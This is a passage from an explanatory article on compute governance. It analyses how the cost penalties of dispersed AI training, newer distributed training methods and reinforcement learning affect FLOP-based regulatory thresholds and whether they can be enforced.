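A company has no financial reason to disperse training to escape a regulation if complying would cost less than the extra cost of dispersal. A colocated run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $28 million in rent, so a cost multiplier of 3 adds about $55 million. A multiplier of 1.2 adds less than $6 million, and dispersal could then be attractive if the rules are expensive to follow.

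On the second view, a determined and well-funded actor can pay the extra cost. A state that considers a model vital to its security will not be deterred by a cost of $55 million. Cost is a greater obstacle for larger runs on small sites. By Rahman's estimates, matching a colocated run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes $3.8 billion of hardware instead of $100 million. The larger figure is nearly three times the British government's commitment of £1 billion. An actor with that much money could build a large cluster unless something other than money prevented it.

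Better methods also make training easier for actors with uneven connections or small machines. Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026), in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, introduce GASLoC, in which machines exchange updates with a few randomly chosen others instead of waiting for all of them. They report that it performs about as well as DiLoCo under ordinary conditions and significantly better when some connections are much slower than others, as they would be in a volunteer network. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) introduces SPES, in which each machine trains only some of the model's parameters, so machines with a single chip can take part with less memory and less traffic.

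Improvements of this kind can at best bring the multiplier down to 1. For the $50 million startup, going from 5 to 1 would raise the dispersed run from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in colocated equivalent. Cheaper chips and better training methods in general have no such limit. At the rates Rahman uses, they multiply what a fixed budget can achieve by about 4 a year, which makes up for a multiplier of 3 in about nine months. A government that relies on the cost of dispersal to keep a particular capability out of reach should therefore expect only a delay.

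Thresholds in FLOP depend on the number of operations performed, regardless of the model's quality, so better training methods do not help a developer reach them. Cheaper chips do, but with price-performance improving 37% a year, they take about three and a half years to offset a hardware multiplier of 3. Because of the learning and size penalties, a dispersed run also reaches the threshold with a weaker model than a colocated run would. In the Folding@home example, the network would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after accounting for idle time, which exceeds the European threshold, but the model would only match one from a colocated run of 2 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

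A rule that covers such a run can still be hard to enforce. Epoch AI notes that if enforcement depends on training happening in large datacentres, dispersed projects limit the size of the models that regulation can affect. The runs that collectives have completed to date are far below either legal threshold.

A shift towards reinforcement learning could change this faster than any new optimiser. Machines that only write answers hardly need to communicate, so their part of the work carries little penalty. If they do 80% of the computing, as in INTELLECT-2, at a multiplier of 1, and the rest has a multiplier of 3, the multiplier for the whole run is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that researchers do not yet understand reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so it is uncertain how much of a future frontier run would have such a low penalty.
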